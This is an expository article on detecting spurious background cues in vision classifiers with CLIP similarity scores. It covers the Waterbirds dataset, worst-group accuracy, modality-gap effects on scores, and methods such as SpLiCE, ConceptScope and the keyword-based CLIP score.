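# Using CLIP similarity scores to detect spurious background cues learned by vision models

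## Background cues, the Waterbirds images and CLIP

Suppose an image classifier sorts pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and labels a gull in a bamboo forest "landbird". The gull looks ordinary, but the forest is an unusual background for a waterbird. In the training images, nearly all the waterbirds had water behind them, and nearly all the birds with trees behind them were landbirds. The classifier has probably learned to rely on the background. To find out which background features accompany a classifier's mistakes and which accompany its correct predictions, researchers can use a second model, CLIP, which measures how well a word fits an image.

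An attribute here is anything visible in an image that a word can name, such as water, a boat or a forest. A spurious cue is an attribute that is correlated with a class in the training data but does not define the class. Water is a spurious cue for waterbirds, since a sparrow in front of a lake is still a landbird. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance would be spurious. The same survey traces such correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more of their time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird picture in a collection carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does.

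Shortcut learning is a model's use of a spurious cue in place of the features that define the class. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a simple network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved this task in at least three ways, by using shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). It used position. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing once position no longer predicted the class. Its accuracy on the images with the same layout could not have shown which of the three rules it had learned.

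This is why high test accuracy can hide a shortcut. Test images are usually a random part of the collection, so they have the same correlations as the rest. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, has many such correlations. Choi and Lim (2025) estimate in *ConceptScope* that about 75% of its leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater, so a classifier that relied largely on sand could still do well on turtles from a random test sample. Collecting more images does not reliably help, since Geirhos and colleagues found that large and varied datasets still contain plenty of shortcuts. Ordinary training does not rule them out either. The classifier gets images and labels, with no statement of what defines a waterbird, and if the background is easier to learn than the shape of a bill, the classifier tends to use the background. Vitry,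 Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, and Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, both still start from this problem.

Association and reliance are easy to confuse. An attribute is associated with a class, or with a classifier's errors, if the two are statistically linked. Reliance is causal, meaning that the classifier's output would change if someone changed the attribute and left the object alone. Association with a class does not imply reliance. Water is associated with waterbirds in the training images, but a classifier could in principle learn from those images and ignore the water. Association with errors is stronger evidence of reliance, but it can also mislead. Gulls photographed in woodland might also be smaller in the frame or half hidden by leaves, and the classifier might fail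 on them for that reason.

*UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, tests first whether a cue is associated with a classifier's predictions and then whether the classifier relies on it. The first test is a quick statistical screen. It takes examples that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one the cue usually goes with, and checks whether the classifier predicts the usual label more often there than in a control group without the cue. Only cues that pass the screen go on to a counterfactual test, which needs altered copies of the examples. For Waterbirds, the screen would compare how often the classifier predicts "waterbird" for landbirds over water and for landbirds over land. Like the screen, CLIP scores provide evidence of association, and showing reliance requires a further argument or experiment.

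### The Waterbirds images

Most of the evidence on whether such scores work comes from Waterbirds, a dataset whose makers deliberately added a known spurious cue, the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took bird photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, which labels each bird's species and provides a mask of its pixels. They used the masks to cut out the birds, then pasted them onto scenes from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. Water scenes are oceans or natural lakes, and land scenes are bamboo forests or broadleaf forests. Seabirds (gulls, albatrosses, puffins and others) and waterfowl (mallards and the like) count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. A gull pasted onto a bamboo forest is therefore a waterbird on a land background.

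"Water" and "land" are coarse labels for the scenes. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) retrieved machine-written captions for the dataset. One describes a gull on a dock with boats in the background, another describes a gull on a rock in the ocean, and several describe a bird on a branch in a bamboo forest. A classifier that has learned to rely on "water" may have learned to rely on several things, such as docks, boats and the ocean.

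In the training set 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. Bird type and background together make four groups, and the supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on making classifiers robust to such cues, gives the number of images in each:

| Images | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 4,795 |
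| Validation | 467 | 466 | 133 | 133 | 1,199 |
| Test | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 | 5,794 |

A rule that used only the background would be right on 95.0% of the training images and 50.0% of the validation images. The validation set can therefore expose the shortcut, which a random sample of the training data could hardly do. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds on purpose, to have enough images to measure accuracy on the rare groups, and they stress that this is not typical. With the training proportions, about 14 of the 1,199 validation images would have been waterbirds on land, instead of 133.

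This makes Waterbirds a fairly easy test for any method that relies on a classifier's mistakes. Choi and Lim note that if the training data link birds to ocean backgrounds and no test image breaks that link, such a method cannot detect the cue or the model's use of it. Waterbirds has many images that break the link.

### Average accuracy and the worst group

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the training images as small as possible, where the loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the $i$-th image and its label, and $\ell$ for the loss, ERM picks

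$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

On Waterbirds $n$ is 4,795, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry about 1.2% of the weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average over all images with the average inside whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

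where $g$ runs over the four groups and $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$. If the waterbirds on land are doing worst, they now carry all the weight. The price is that someone has to record the group of every training image, which means knowing the spurious cue beforehand.

The matching measure is worst-group accuracy, a classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it handles worst. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but 60.0% on the worst group. The average can be this much higher because the rare groups barely affect it. The test set is balanced, so they weighted each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training images. With those weights, a classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

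Group DRO did not fix this by itself. A large network trained to convergence fits every training image, including those in rare groups, so the loss is close to zero in all four groups and Group DRO has almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. Trained this way, Group DRO got 76.9% on the worst group in Waterbirds, and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it did no better than ERM. The methods differed much more when Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for Group DRO, and after only one pass through the training data it was 6.7% for ERM and 86.0% for Group DRO. An ERM network that cannot fit everything does poorly on the rare groups because errors there raise the average loss very little.

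Worst-group accuracy for ERM on Waterbirds depends a good deal on the training set-up, so a single figure means little (*ExMap* lists 76.8% for its own ERM classifier). It also shows only an association between backgrounds and errors. *ExMap* comes closer to testing reliance on the background by removing it from the images, which lowered the ERM classifier's accuracy from 98.1% to 44.2%. Some of that drop may have occurred because images without backgrounds are unlike anything in the training set.

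### CLIP as the measuring instrument

The four groups in Waterbirds are known because its makers assembled the pictures. An ordinary collection of photographs has no labels showing which ones contain water, boats or bamboo, and adding them by hand is expensive. CLIP offers a way to avoid this labelling.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns a word or sentence into an embedding of the same length. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes how both encoders are trained on images paired with texts. The training is contrastive, which means it adjusts the encoders so that the embeddings of an image and its own text become more similar, while those of an image and some other text become less similar. For example, the embedding of a photograph of a gull on a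 pier moves towards that of its own caption and away from that of a caption about a birthday cake. After training on a great many pairs, an image and a text that describes it tend to have similar embeddings, even if neither was in the training data.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If $e_I$ is the embedding of image $I$ and $e_T$ that of text $T$, then

$$\text{sim}(I, T) = \frac{e_I \cdot e_T}{\|e_I\| \, \|e_T\|},$$

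which is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Nobody has to fix a list of attributes in advance, because the text encoder accepts any word.

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, turned this into a method for finding spurious cues. The method uses an audited classifier, which is the model under investigation, and a scoring model, CLIP. In their Waterbirds experiments, the audited classifier is a ResNet-50 trained on those images. For each class, the method divides the validation images into those the audited classifier labels correctly and those it mislabels. CLIP then measures a candidate word's average similarity to the images in each set.

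CLIP has no access to the internals of the audited classifier. Its similarity between "boat" and a given photograph is the same whichever classifier is being audited, and reflects whatever associations CLIP learned in its own training. Information about the classifier enters only through the split between the images it misclassified and those it classified correctly. A word's CLIP score is the difference between how well the word fits the misclassified images and how well it fits the correct ones. A word with a clearly positive score names an attribute associated with the errors, and so a possible spurious cue. For the waterbird class, Kim and colleagues found "bamboo forest" this way, among other words.

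## Measuring how strongly a word goes with a class

The method of Kim and colleagues compares averages, each measuring how well a word fits a set of images. The calculation is the same whether the set is a class's misclassified images or the whole class.

Take the word "water" and a set of boat photographs. CLIP first embeds each photograph and the word, which usually stands inside a short phrase such as "a photo of water". The next step divides each embedding by its own length, so that all of them have length 1 and differ only in direction. The dot product of an image vector and a text vector is then their cosine similarity (a textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), defines CLIP's similarity through the same steps). Averaging over the photographs gives the mean similarity. With $v_I$ for the unit vector of image $I$, $t_w$ for that of the phrase $w$, and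 $S$ for the set of images,

$$\bar{s}(S,w)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{I\in S} t_w\cdot v_I \;=\; t_w\cdot m_S, \qquad m_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{I\in S} v_I .$$

The mean similarity equals the dot product of the text embedding with the mean image embedding $m_S$, because a dot product distributes over addition. One can therefore compute $m_S$ once and then test thousands of words with one dot product each. However, the measure doesn't reflect how the similarities are spread within the set, so a hundred photographs that each show a little water can score the same as fifty seascapes mixed with fifty pictures of dry land.

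This example uses invented numbers and embeddings with two entries, instead of the 512 in ViT-B/32, a common version of CLIP. Suppose the text encoder gives (3, 4) for "water". Its length is 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8). Two boat photographs have the embeddings (8, 6) and (5, 0), which scale to the unit vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). Their similarities to "water" are 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.78. Averaging the two unit image vectors first gives (0.9, 0.3), and the dot product of that mean with (0.6, 0.8) is also 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78.

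The mean embedding in this example has length 0.95, because the embeddings of the two photographs point in different directions. It should keep that length, because dividing by it would raise the result to 0.82, and this rescaling would inflate the scores of more varied sets even more.

### Why a single value says little

Real similarities are far lower than 0.78. *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposed CLIP similarity as a measure of caption quality, reports no negative cosines in four collections of captions. The values were mostly between about 0 and 0.4, so the metric multiplies them by 2.5 to spread them over the range from 0 to 1. (CLIPScore is different from the CLIP score of Kim and colleagues.) *Faster Diffusion* (2023), a paper on image generation, notes that some later work skips the multiplication. As a result, published scores are around 0.75 in some papers and around 0.3 in others,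 a gap that doesn't reflect a difference in quality.

*Modest-Align* (2025) reports similarity scores from ViT-B/32 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The mean similarity between a photograph and its own caption was 0.305. About 87% of the pairs fell between 0.25 and 0.35, and fewer than 1 in 400 exceeded 0.40. Scores were lower on Visual Genome, whose texts describe regions of a picture, with 41% of pairs below 0.25 against 5% in COCO. A single word for a background feature is more like a region description than a full caption, so "water" should score low even in photographs with plenty of it.

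The meaning of a CLIP similarity score depends on the alternatives, and a score of 0.27 does not mean a 27% match. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) tested this by having CLIP choose which of four utterances belonged to a video frame. CLIP was almost always wrong when the true pair had a low similarity and almost always right when it had a high one, and its accuracy rose steeply in between. People's accuracy depended less on the score, which suggests that CLIP gives low similarities to some pairs that people match correctly.

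Even good matches score far below 1, partly because images and texts occupy separate regions of the embedding space, a separation called the modality gap. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that two of the 512 entries in an embedding were enough to tell every COCO image from every COCO caption. Researchers usually measure the gap as the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding (*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, 2026). For comparison, the distance between two individual unit vectors ranges from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). On COCO, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, measured gaps of 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 for OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and 1.05 for SigLIP2 (a newer, similar model). Training makes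 matching pairs more similar than other pairs, but *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) notes that matching pairs can still remain far apart.

Researchers have not agreed on what causes the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) lists several competing explanations. Some attribute the gap to the untrained networks, whose outputs already lie in separate narrow cones, and others to a training loss that gets stuck before the two regions merge. *Cross the Gap* (2025) adds that the loss constrains only image-to-text similarities, not those between two images or two texts. Dhimoïla and colleagues trace the gap to features that are active only for images or only for texts, which they could remove without harming performance. Other attempts to reduce the gap have been less successful, and *When Modality Gap Reduction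 Fails* (2026) cites several findings that a smaller gap does not always give better results.

Text embeddings are much closer to one another than to any image embedding. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) put "not" in front of thousands of words and found an average cosine similarity of 0.87 between each word and its negation in OpenCLIP. So "not water" is probably a poor probe for dry land, because its embedding is too similar to that of "water". They also found that similarities between COCO images and captions concentrated near zero in OpenCLIP, while pairs of images or pairs of captions averaged about 0.3. Any threshold for deciding that a word fits would have to change with the scoring model.

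Each phrase also has a different baseline score. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) reports that specific words such as "zebra" get high similarities when they are correct, whereas captions made of common words such as "man" and "car" get low ones even when every word is correct. If "albatross" scores 0.29 on a set of images and "water" scores 0.23, albatrosses do not necessarily appear in more of the images than water does. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) compared single words with phrases that add a second word, and found that a correct addition usually raised the similarity but an incorrect one often left it almost unchanged. "White horse" can therefore score nearly as well as "horse" on a picture of a brown horse, and the score for a phrase like "boat on water" may come entirely from the water.

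Images have offsets too. Levi and Gilboa computed each COCO image's average similarity to all the other images, which they call its conformity. Conformity was high for common scenes that could be anywhere and low for pictures of distinctive people or objects. In *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect between images and texts. They measured each image's similarity to the template "a photo of a" with no class name in it. Images that fit this blank template better also got higher similarities for every class name inserted into it, so a picture can score higher on "a photo of water" because it is a more typical photograph.

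The wording of the template also matters, as shown by tests of zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class whose phrase is most similar to the image. Across eleven datasets, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that replacing bare class names with full templates raised average accuracy from 62.12% to 64.00%, although 4.93% of the images went from correctly to incorrectly classified. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, accuracy fell from 46.38% to 42.38%, possibly because "a photo of a" describes such images poorly. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) reports an extreme case in a CLIP variant with a curved embedding space. The variant's average accuracy over three datasets was 3.26% with the datasets' customary templates and 42.11% with a general photo template.

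The usual remedy is to average over several templates. *AnchorScore* (2026) normalises the embedding of a class name in each of three templates and takes their mean, while Dhimoïla and colleagues average about 80 descriptions for ImageNet classes. Wording may change the level of the scores more than the information in them. *DEFTS* (2026) compared three styles of template and found that better ones raised zero-shot accuracy but made little difference to how well the subspace spanned by the class names could separate the classes.

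### What cancels when two sets are compared

Most of these problems shrink if the same phrase is the yardstick for two sets of images. For sets $A$ and $B$, the difference in mean similarity is

$$D(w)=\bar{s}(A,w)-\bar{s}(B,w)=t_w\cdot(m_A-m_B).$$

If every image embedding contains the same constant vector, as the modality gap roughly implies, that vector appears in both $m_A$ and $m_B$ and drops out. To see what happens to the other offsets, it helps to split a similarity into four parts:

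$$t_w\cdot v_I \approx a + b_w + c_I + f(I,w).$$

Here $a$ is the general level for the scoring model, $b_w$ is the offset of the phrase, $c_I$ is the offset of the image, and $f(I,w)$ is the part that reflects how well this phrase fits this image. The split is an idealisation, but it shows where each offset goes. Subtracting the mean for $B$ from the mean for $A$ gives

$$D(w)\approx (\bar{c}_A-\bar{c}_B) + (\bar{f}_A(w)-\bar{f}_B(w)).$$

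The general level and the phrase's offset cancel, as does the effect of the template to the extent that it is the same for every image. The image offsets cancel only if their average is the same in both sets. If the boat pictures are more typical photographs than the car pictures, every phrase will look somewhat more associated with boats.

Because this leftover is the same for all phrases, it does not change their ranking. It does move the zero point, so a small positive difference for "water" may mean nothing. One could estimate the leftover with a phrase that has no content and subtract it. (Zhang, Chen and colleagues use empty prompts such as "a photo of nothing" in a similar spirit, to even out template effects when they adapt CLIP to a new task.)

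Two other effects do not cancel in $D(w)$. First, phrases differ not only in their usual similarity but also in how much it changes when the attribute is present. The presence of a zebra might raise the similarity for "zebra" by 0.10, while the presence of trees raises it for "outdoors" by only 0.02, so the size of $D(w)$ does not measure how much more common the attribute is. Second, the two sets of images may differ in many ways at once. "Water" may score higher on images of boats partly because CLIP associates boats with water, whether or not any water is visible.

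### One class against another

The simplest use of $D(w)$ compares one class with another. Suppose a dataset has photographs of boats and cars, and CLIP gives the following mean similarities (the numbers are again invented, but of a realistic size):

| Phrase | Boat photos | Car photos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "water" | 0.24 | 0.19 | +0.05 |
| "road" | 0.20 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| "sky" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
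| "a photo of something" | 0.22 | 0.21 | +0.01 |

The differences show that "water" distinguishes boats from cars and "sky" does not, even though "sky" has the highest score in the boat column. The contentless phrase in the last row scores 0.01 higher for the boat photos, which suggests that they have a slightly higher offset. Subtracting this 0.01 from the differences leaves +0.04 for "water" and −0.04 for "road".

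Whether chance could explain a difference of 0.04 depends on the number of images. The counts in *Modest-Align* imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.035 for COCO photographs and their captions. If similarities to "water" vary about as much within each class, then with 100 photographs per class the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.005. A difference of 0.04 would then be very unlikely to arise by chance, although the same difference between two single photographs would mean little. Averaging reduces this random variation but does not remove an image offset shared by a whole class.

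This calculation uses only the photographs, their class labels and CLIP. It does not involve a classifier, and the result describes the dataset as CLIP represents it.

### Finding links in real datasets

Bhalla and colleagues use a more elaborate measure than mean similarity. Their method, SpLiCE, rewrites each image embedding as a weighted sum of a few word embeddings. The vocabulary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, which they took from the most frequent ones in a large collection of web captions. To deal with the modality gap, they subtract the mean image embedding from the images and the mean word embedding from the words, then normalise again. If $z$ is the resulting image embedding and the columns of $C$ are the word embeddings, SpLiCE looks for non-negative weights $u$ that solve

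$$\min_{u\ge 0}\;\|Cu-z\|_2^2+2\lambda\|u\|_1 .$$

The first term measures how well the weighted words reproduce the image. The second penalizes the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero and typically leaves between 5 and 20 words per image. Averaging the weights over the images in a class gives a profile of that class.

Plain similarity scores each word separately, so "sea", "ocean" and "water" can all score high for the same beach scene. In SpLiCE, a word's weight depends on the other words. Once "ocean" accounts for most of the scene, adding weight to "water" increases the sparsity penalty more than it improves the fit. This makes the profile easier to read, but a weight of zero for "water" does not mean that there is no water, since a near-synonym may have received the weight instead.

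The method finds plausible links between words and classes. In CIFAR100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, Bhalla and colleagues found "desert" more often in the camel images than in the kangaroo images. They show the two distributions but give no number summarizing the difference. Their evidence is more solid for the "woman" class. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among its ten most common words, while the only clothing words in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then checked the pictures by hand and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

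Waterbirds allows a better check, because its makers set how strongly background and class are linked. In the training images, the average SpLiCE weight of "bamboo" was 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds, a ratio of 28. In the validation and test images, where the backgrounds are balanced within each class, the weights were 0.010 for landbirds and 0.008 for waterbirds. The measure follows the composition of the dataset quite closely, though a small difference between the classes remains even on balanced data.

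CLIP is not essential for this kind of analysis. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, work from captions alone. Their program extracts the noun phrases from every caption and groups those with similar meanings, so that "individuals", "guys" and "so many people" end up in one group. It then records which groups occur in the caption of each image and computes the correlation between every pair of groups. The measure is the phi coefficient,

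$$\phi=\frac{x_{11}x_{00}-x_{10}x_{01}}{\sqrt{x_{1*}\,x_{0*}\,x_{*0}\,x_{*1}}},$$

where $x_{11}$ counts the images whose captions mention both attributes, $x_{00}$ those that mention neither, and $x_{10}$ and $x_{01}$ those that mention only one. The factors under the root count the images with and without each attribute. Phi is near 0 for attributes that occur together only as often as chance would have it.

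In COCO, 92.4% of kite photographs show a person, yet phi for kites and people is just 0.102. The coefficient is small mainly because kites are rare and people are common. Only about 2% of COCO images contain a kite, so if half of all images contained people, phi could not exceed 0.14 even if every kite photograph included a person. For someone looking for shortcuts, comparing the share of kite photographs that show people with the share among other photographs is more informative than phi.

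Captions are also imperfect because people leave things out. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues compared 20 attributes from COCO captions with the dataset's object labels. The presence of an attribute in the captions correlated only moderately with the labels (0.545), but the strength of the links between attributes agreed better (0.781). Both estimates have wide confidence intervals, but it makes sense that errors about individual images would partly average out over a dataset. Mean similarity relies on the same effect.

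### Deciding which links are spurious

A strong link need not be spurious. Visible teeth go with smiling and waves go with the ocean, and a classifier can reasonably use either link. Neither phi nor $D(w)$ distinguishes these from spurious links such as cats on couches. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues have a person review the correlated pairs and pick the ones that could do harm in the task at hand.

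In ConceptScope (October 2025), Choi and Lim try to automate this step. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image representations instead of starting from words. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each representation from a large set of features, few of which are active at any time. A feature might respond to sand or to turtle shells. A language model writes a description of each feature for human readers, but the analysis does not use the descriptions. A feature's strength in a class is its average activation over the class's images, which is the same averaging as before with activations in place of word similarities. Across six labelled datasets, activations correlated at 0.71 with CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name.

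To decide whether a feature belongs to a class, ConceptScope edits the images. It covers the region where the feature is active and measures how much CLIP's similarity to the class name falls, then keeps only that region and measures how much similarity remains. A turtle's shell should score high on both tests, and the sand around it should score low. Features with a high combined score are "target" concepts, and the rest are "context". A context concept counts as a "bias" if its strength is more than one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts of that class. Choi and Lim found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class in the datasets they examined.

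The automated method has two weaknesses. It uses CLIP to test what defines a class, so if CLIP associates sand with turtles, sand will look more like part of the turtle than it should. The threshold for a bias also compares a concept with other concepts in the same class, not with the same concept in other classes. A background that is equally common in every class could therefore pass the threshold in all of them, although it would be useless as a shortcut. The comparison of "water" in boat photos and car photos avoids this second problem.

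ConceptScope does well on benchmarks with known cues. The score is the percentage of images that show a candidate cue, among the ten that a method links most strongly to it. ConceptScope scored 100% on Waterbirds, as did two methods that train a classifier and then study its errors. On NICO++, a harder collection with several levels of bias, ConceptScope scored 73–74%, while the better of those two methods scored 60–67%. These results suggest that it is unnecessary to examine a classifier's errors to find out which cues a dataset contains.

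### From an opportunity to a shortcut

When a class is linked to an attribute, a classifier could learn to predict the class from the attribute. For example, if people appear in nearly all the kite photographs, a classifier can lower its training loss by using people as a sign of kites. Whether it does so depends on how easy the kites themselves are to learn, and on the network and the training method.

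Zhang, Fryer and colleagues trained a kite classifier that had an accuracy of 0.979 on images with people and 0.947 on the 7.6% without. The 3.2-point difference suggests a mild shortcut. The effect was much larger for televisions and chairs. A television classifier averaged 0.893 over the four combinations of the two objects, but only 0.726 on images with a chair and no television. For cats and keyboards, the worst combination was just 2.4 points below the average. When the researchers changed how often each image appeared in training so that televisions and chairs were no longer correlated, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 0.726 to 0.842. This is better evidence than the gap alone, because it shows that the correlation in the training data contributed to the errors.

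Choi and Lim looked for the same pattern in 34 ready-made ImageNet classifiers. They sorted test images by whether the target and bias concepts of their class were stronger or weaker than average. Accuracy was highest where both were strong, then where only the target was strong, then where only the bias was strong, and lowest where both were weak. So the object matters more than its usual surroundings, but both go with accuracy. These are still associations. For example, a turtle away from the beach may be harder to recognise because it is under murky water.

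Bhalla and colleagues also tested a simple classifier that takes SpLiCE weights as input. On Waterbirds, it correctly classified 98% of landbirds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land. When they set the weights for "bamboo", "forest", "hiking" and similar words to zero, accuracy rose to 60% on waterbirds on land and fell only to 97% on landbirds on land. The edit changed the classifier's output, so the classifier did rely on those words.

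The result does not carry over to other classifiers trained on the same images. The Waterbirds classifiers that Sagawa and colleagues trained differed widely in worst-group accuracy, depending on the training method and settings. The weight of "bamboo" in the training images is the same for all of them, and so is any difference in mean similarity between the two classes. A comparison must include a classifier's own predictions to show anything specific to that classifier.

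## Comparing misclassified with correctly classified images

The CLIP score of Kim and colleagues uses the audited classifier's predictions. It applies $D(w)$ within a single class to compare the images the classifier gets wrong with those it gets right.

Among the landbirds in a validation set, those that the classifier calls waterbirds form the set $W$, and those it labels correctly form the set $C$. With $\bar{s}$ for mean similarity, as before, the score of a candidate word $w$ (the candidates come from machine-written captions of the misclassified images) is

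$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(w)=\bar{s}(W,w)-\bar{s}(C,w)=t_w\cdot(m_W-m_C).$$

A word with a negative score fits the correctly classified images better on average than the misclassified ones. Kim and colleagues calculated the scores for 19,867 face images in 33 seconds on one graphics card, compared with about half an hour to generate the captions.

Kim and colleagues report cosine differences multiplied by 100, the usual scaling in code for CLIP. Their score of 3.41 for "ocean" among landbirds therefore means that the average cosine is 0.0341 higher for the misclassified images. The formula omits this factor, so it cannot produce a value above 2, whereas the reported score for "swings" among ImageNet's horizontal bars is 7.01. All scores below include the factor of 100.

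The audited classifier affects the score only through the split into $W$ and $C$, so its confidence makes no difference. A landbird classified as a waterbird with 51% probability counts as much as one at 99%. If two classifiers make the same mistakes, every word gets the same score for both, even if one relies on the background and the other fails for an unrelated reason. In a dataset with many classes, the score also does not depend on which wrong class the classifier predicted. A mislabelled photograph can also end up in $W$, although the classifier may have predicted its true class.

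### The scores for landbirds and waterbirds

In the Waterbirds experiment, the audited classifier was a ResNet-50 trained with ERM. It labelled 89.9% of the 933 landbirds and 75.6% of the 266 waterbirds in the validation set correctly, which leaves 94 misclassified landbirds and 65 misclassified waterbirds. (Elsewhere in their appendix, Kim and colleagues give 86.66% and 91.24% for the two classes. No whole number of images out of 266 or 933 yields those percentages, but 1,039 and 1,094 out of 1,199 do, so they are probably the overall accuracies of the ERM classifier and a Group DRO classifier.)

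The table below shows 10 of the 20 words for each class. The accuracy columns give the subgroup accuracy, which here is the accuracy on the class's images with the word in their captions.

| Landbirds | Score | Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | Score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ocean | 3.41 | 44.4 | forest | 2.12 | 61.5 |
| beach | 2.83 | 74.7 | woods | 1.94 | 62.5 |
| surfer | 2.73 | 55.6 | tree | 1.45 | 41.7 |
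| boat | 2.16 | 64.7 | branch | 1.20 | 35.7 |
| water | 1.38 | 75.0 | prey | 0.20 | 70.0 |
| lake | 1.17 | 80.0 | wild | 0.19 | 75.0 |
| kite | 0.67 | 64.6 | species | −0.05 | 74.2 |
| pond | −0.47 | 87.0 | bird flying | −0.42 | 75.0 |
| species in flight | −0.92 | 44.4 | eagle | −0.69 | 95.5 |
| bird | −1.64 | 93.8 | great bird | −0.80 | 0.0 |

The top words for landbirds name water or things near it, and the top words for waterbirds name trees. These words are more specific than the dataset's background labels. On images captioned with "ocean", the classifier recognises fewer than half of the landbirds, compared with about nine in ten overall.

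"Ocean" is the top word for landbirds, even though landbirds in the training images were nearly always on land, because the score is high for words that describe images where the shortcut fails. A classifier that uses a land background as a sign of a landbird will be right about landbirds on land whatever the bird looks like. It will tend to be wrong about landbirds on water, so water is common among its errors. The high-scoring words for a class therefore name the opposite of the cue that the classifier uses to recognise that class. Kim and colleagues make this point with CelebA. Among blond celebrities, "man" is associated with the classifier's errors, while being a woman helps it predict "blond". The score for "man" was 1.22, and the classifier recognised only 38.2% of the blond people whose captions contained that word, compared with 86.0% of all blond people.

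With two classes, the high-scoring words for one class are also candidates for the cue that the classifier uses to recognise the other. "Ocean" hurts landbirds because it is a sign of waterbirds. With many classes, someone has to look at the wrong predictions to find out which class a word points to. In ImageNet, "flower" scored 1.03 for ants, and Kim and colleagues found that the classifier tended to call ants on flowers bees. (The audited classifier in that experiment was itself a CLIP model, so the two roles were less separate than usual.)

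A high score can also occur without a shortcut. Kim and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with copies that had artificial snow added, and computed scores for all classes together. "Snow falling" scored 3.05, and accuracy on images with that phrase in the caption was 27.9%, against 64.6% overall. The snow probably caused errors by obscuring the objects, whether or not the classifier had learned to link snow with any class. Kim and colleagues define a bias as an attribute whose images the classifier often gets wrong. This definition is too broad for detecting spurious cues because it covers both shortcuts and attributes that obscure the object.

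### What the number contains

The score mixes two quantities, and a simplified model separates them. Suppose that an image's similarity to "water" depends only on whether the image shows water. Images with water have an average similarity of $\mu_1$ and images without it have an average of $\mu_0$. If a share $q_W$ of the misclassified images and a share $q_C$ of the correct ones show water, the two mean similarities are

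$$\bar{s}(W,w)=q_W\,\mu_1+(1-q_W)\,\mu_0,\qquad \bar{s}(C,w)=q_C\,\mu_1+(1-q_C)\,\mu_0 .$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(w)=(q_W-q_C)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The score for water is the product of two factors. The first is how much more common water is among the misclassified images than among the correctly classified ones. The second is how much CLIP's similarity increases when an image shows water, which depends on the CLIP model and the word used. The score can equal the second factor only if every misclassified image shows water and no correctly classified image does.

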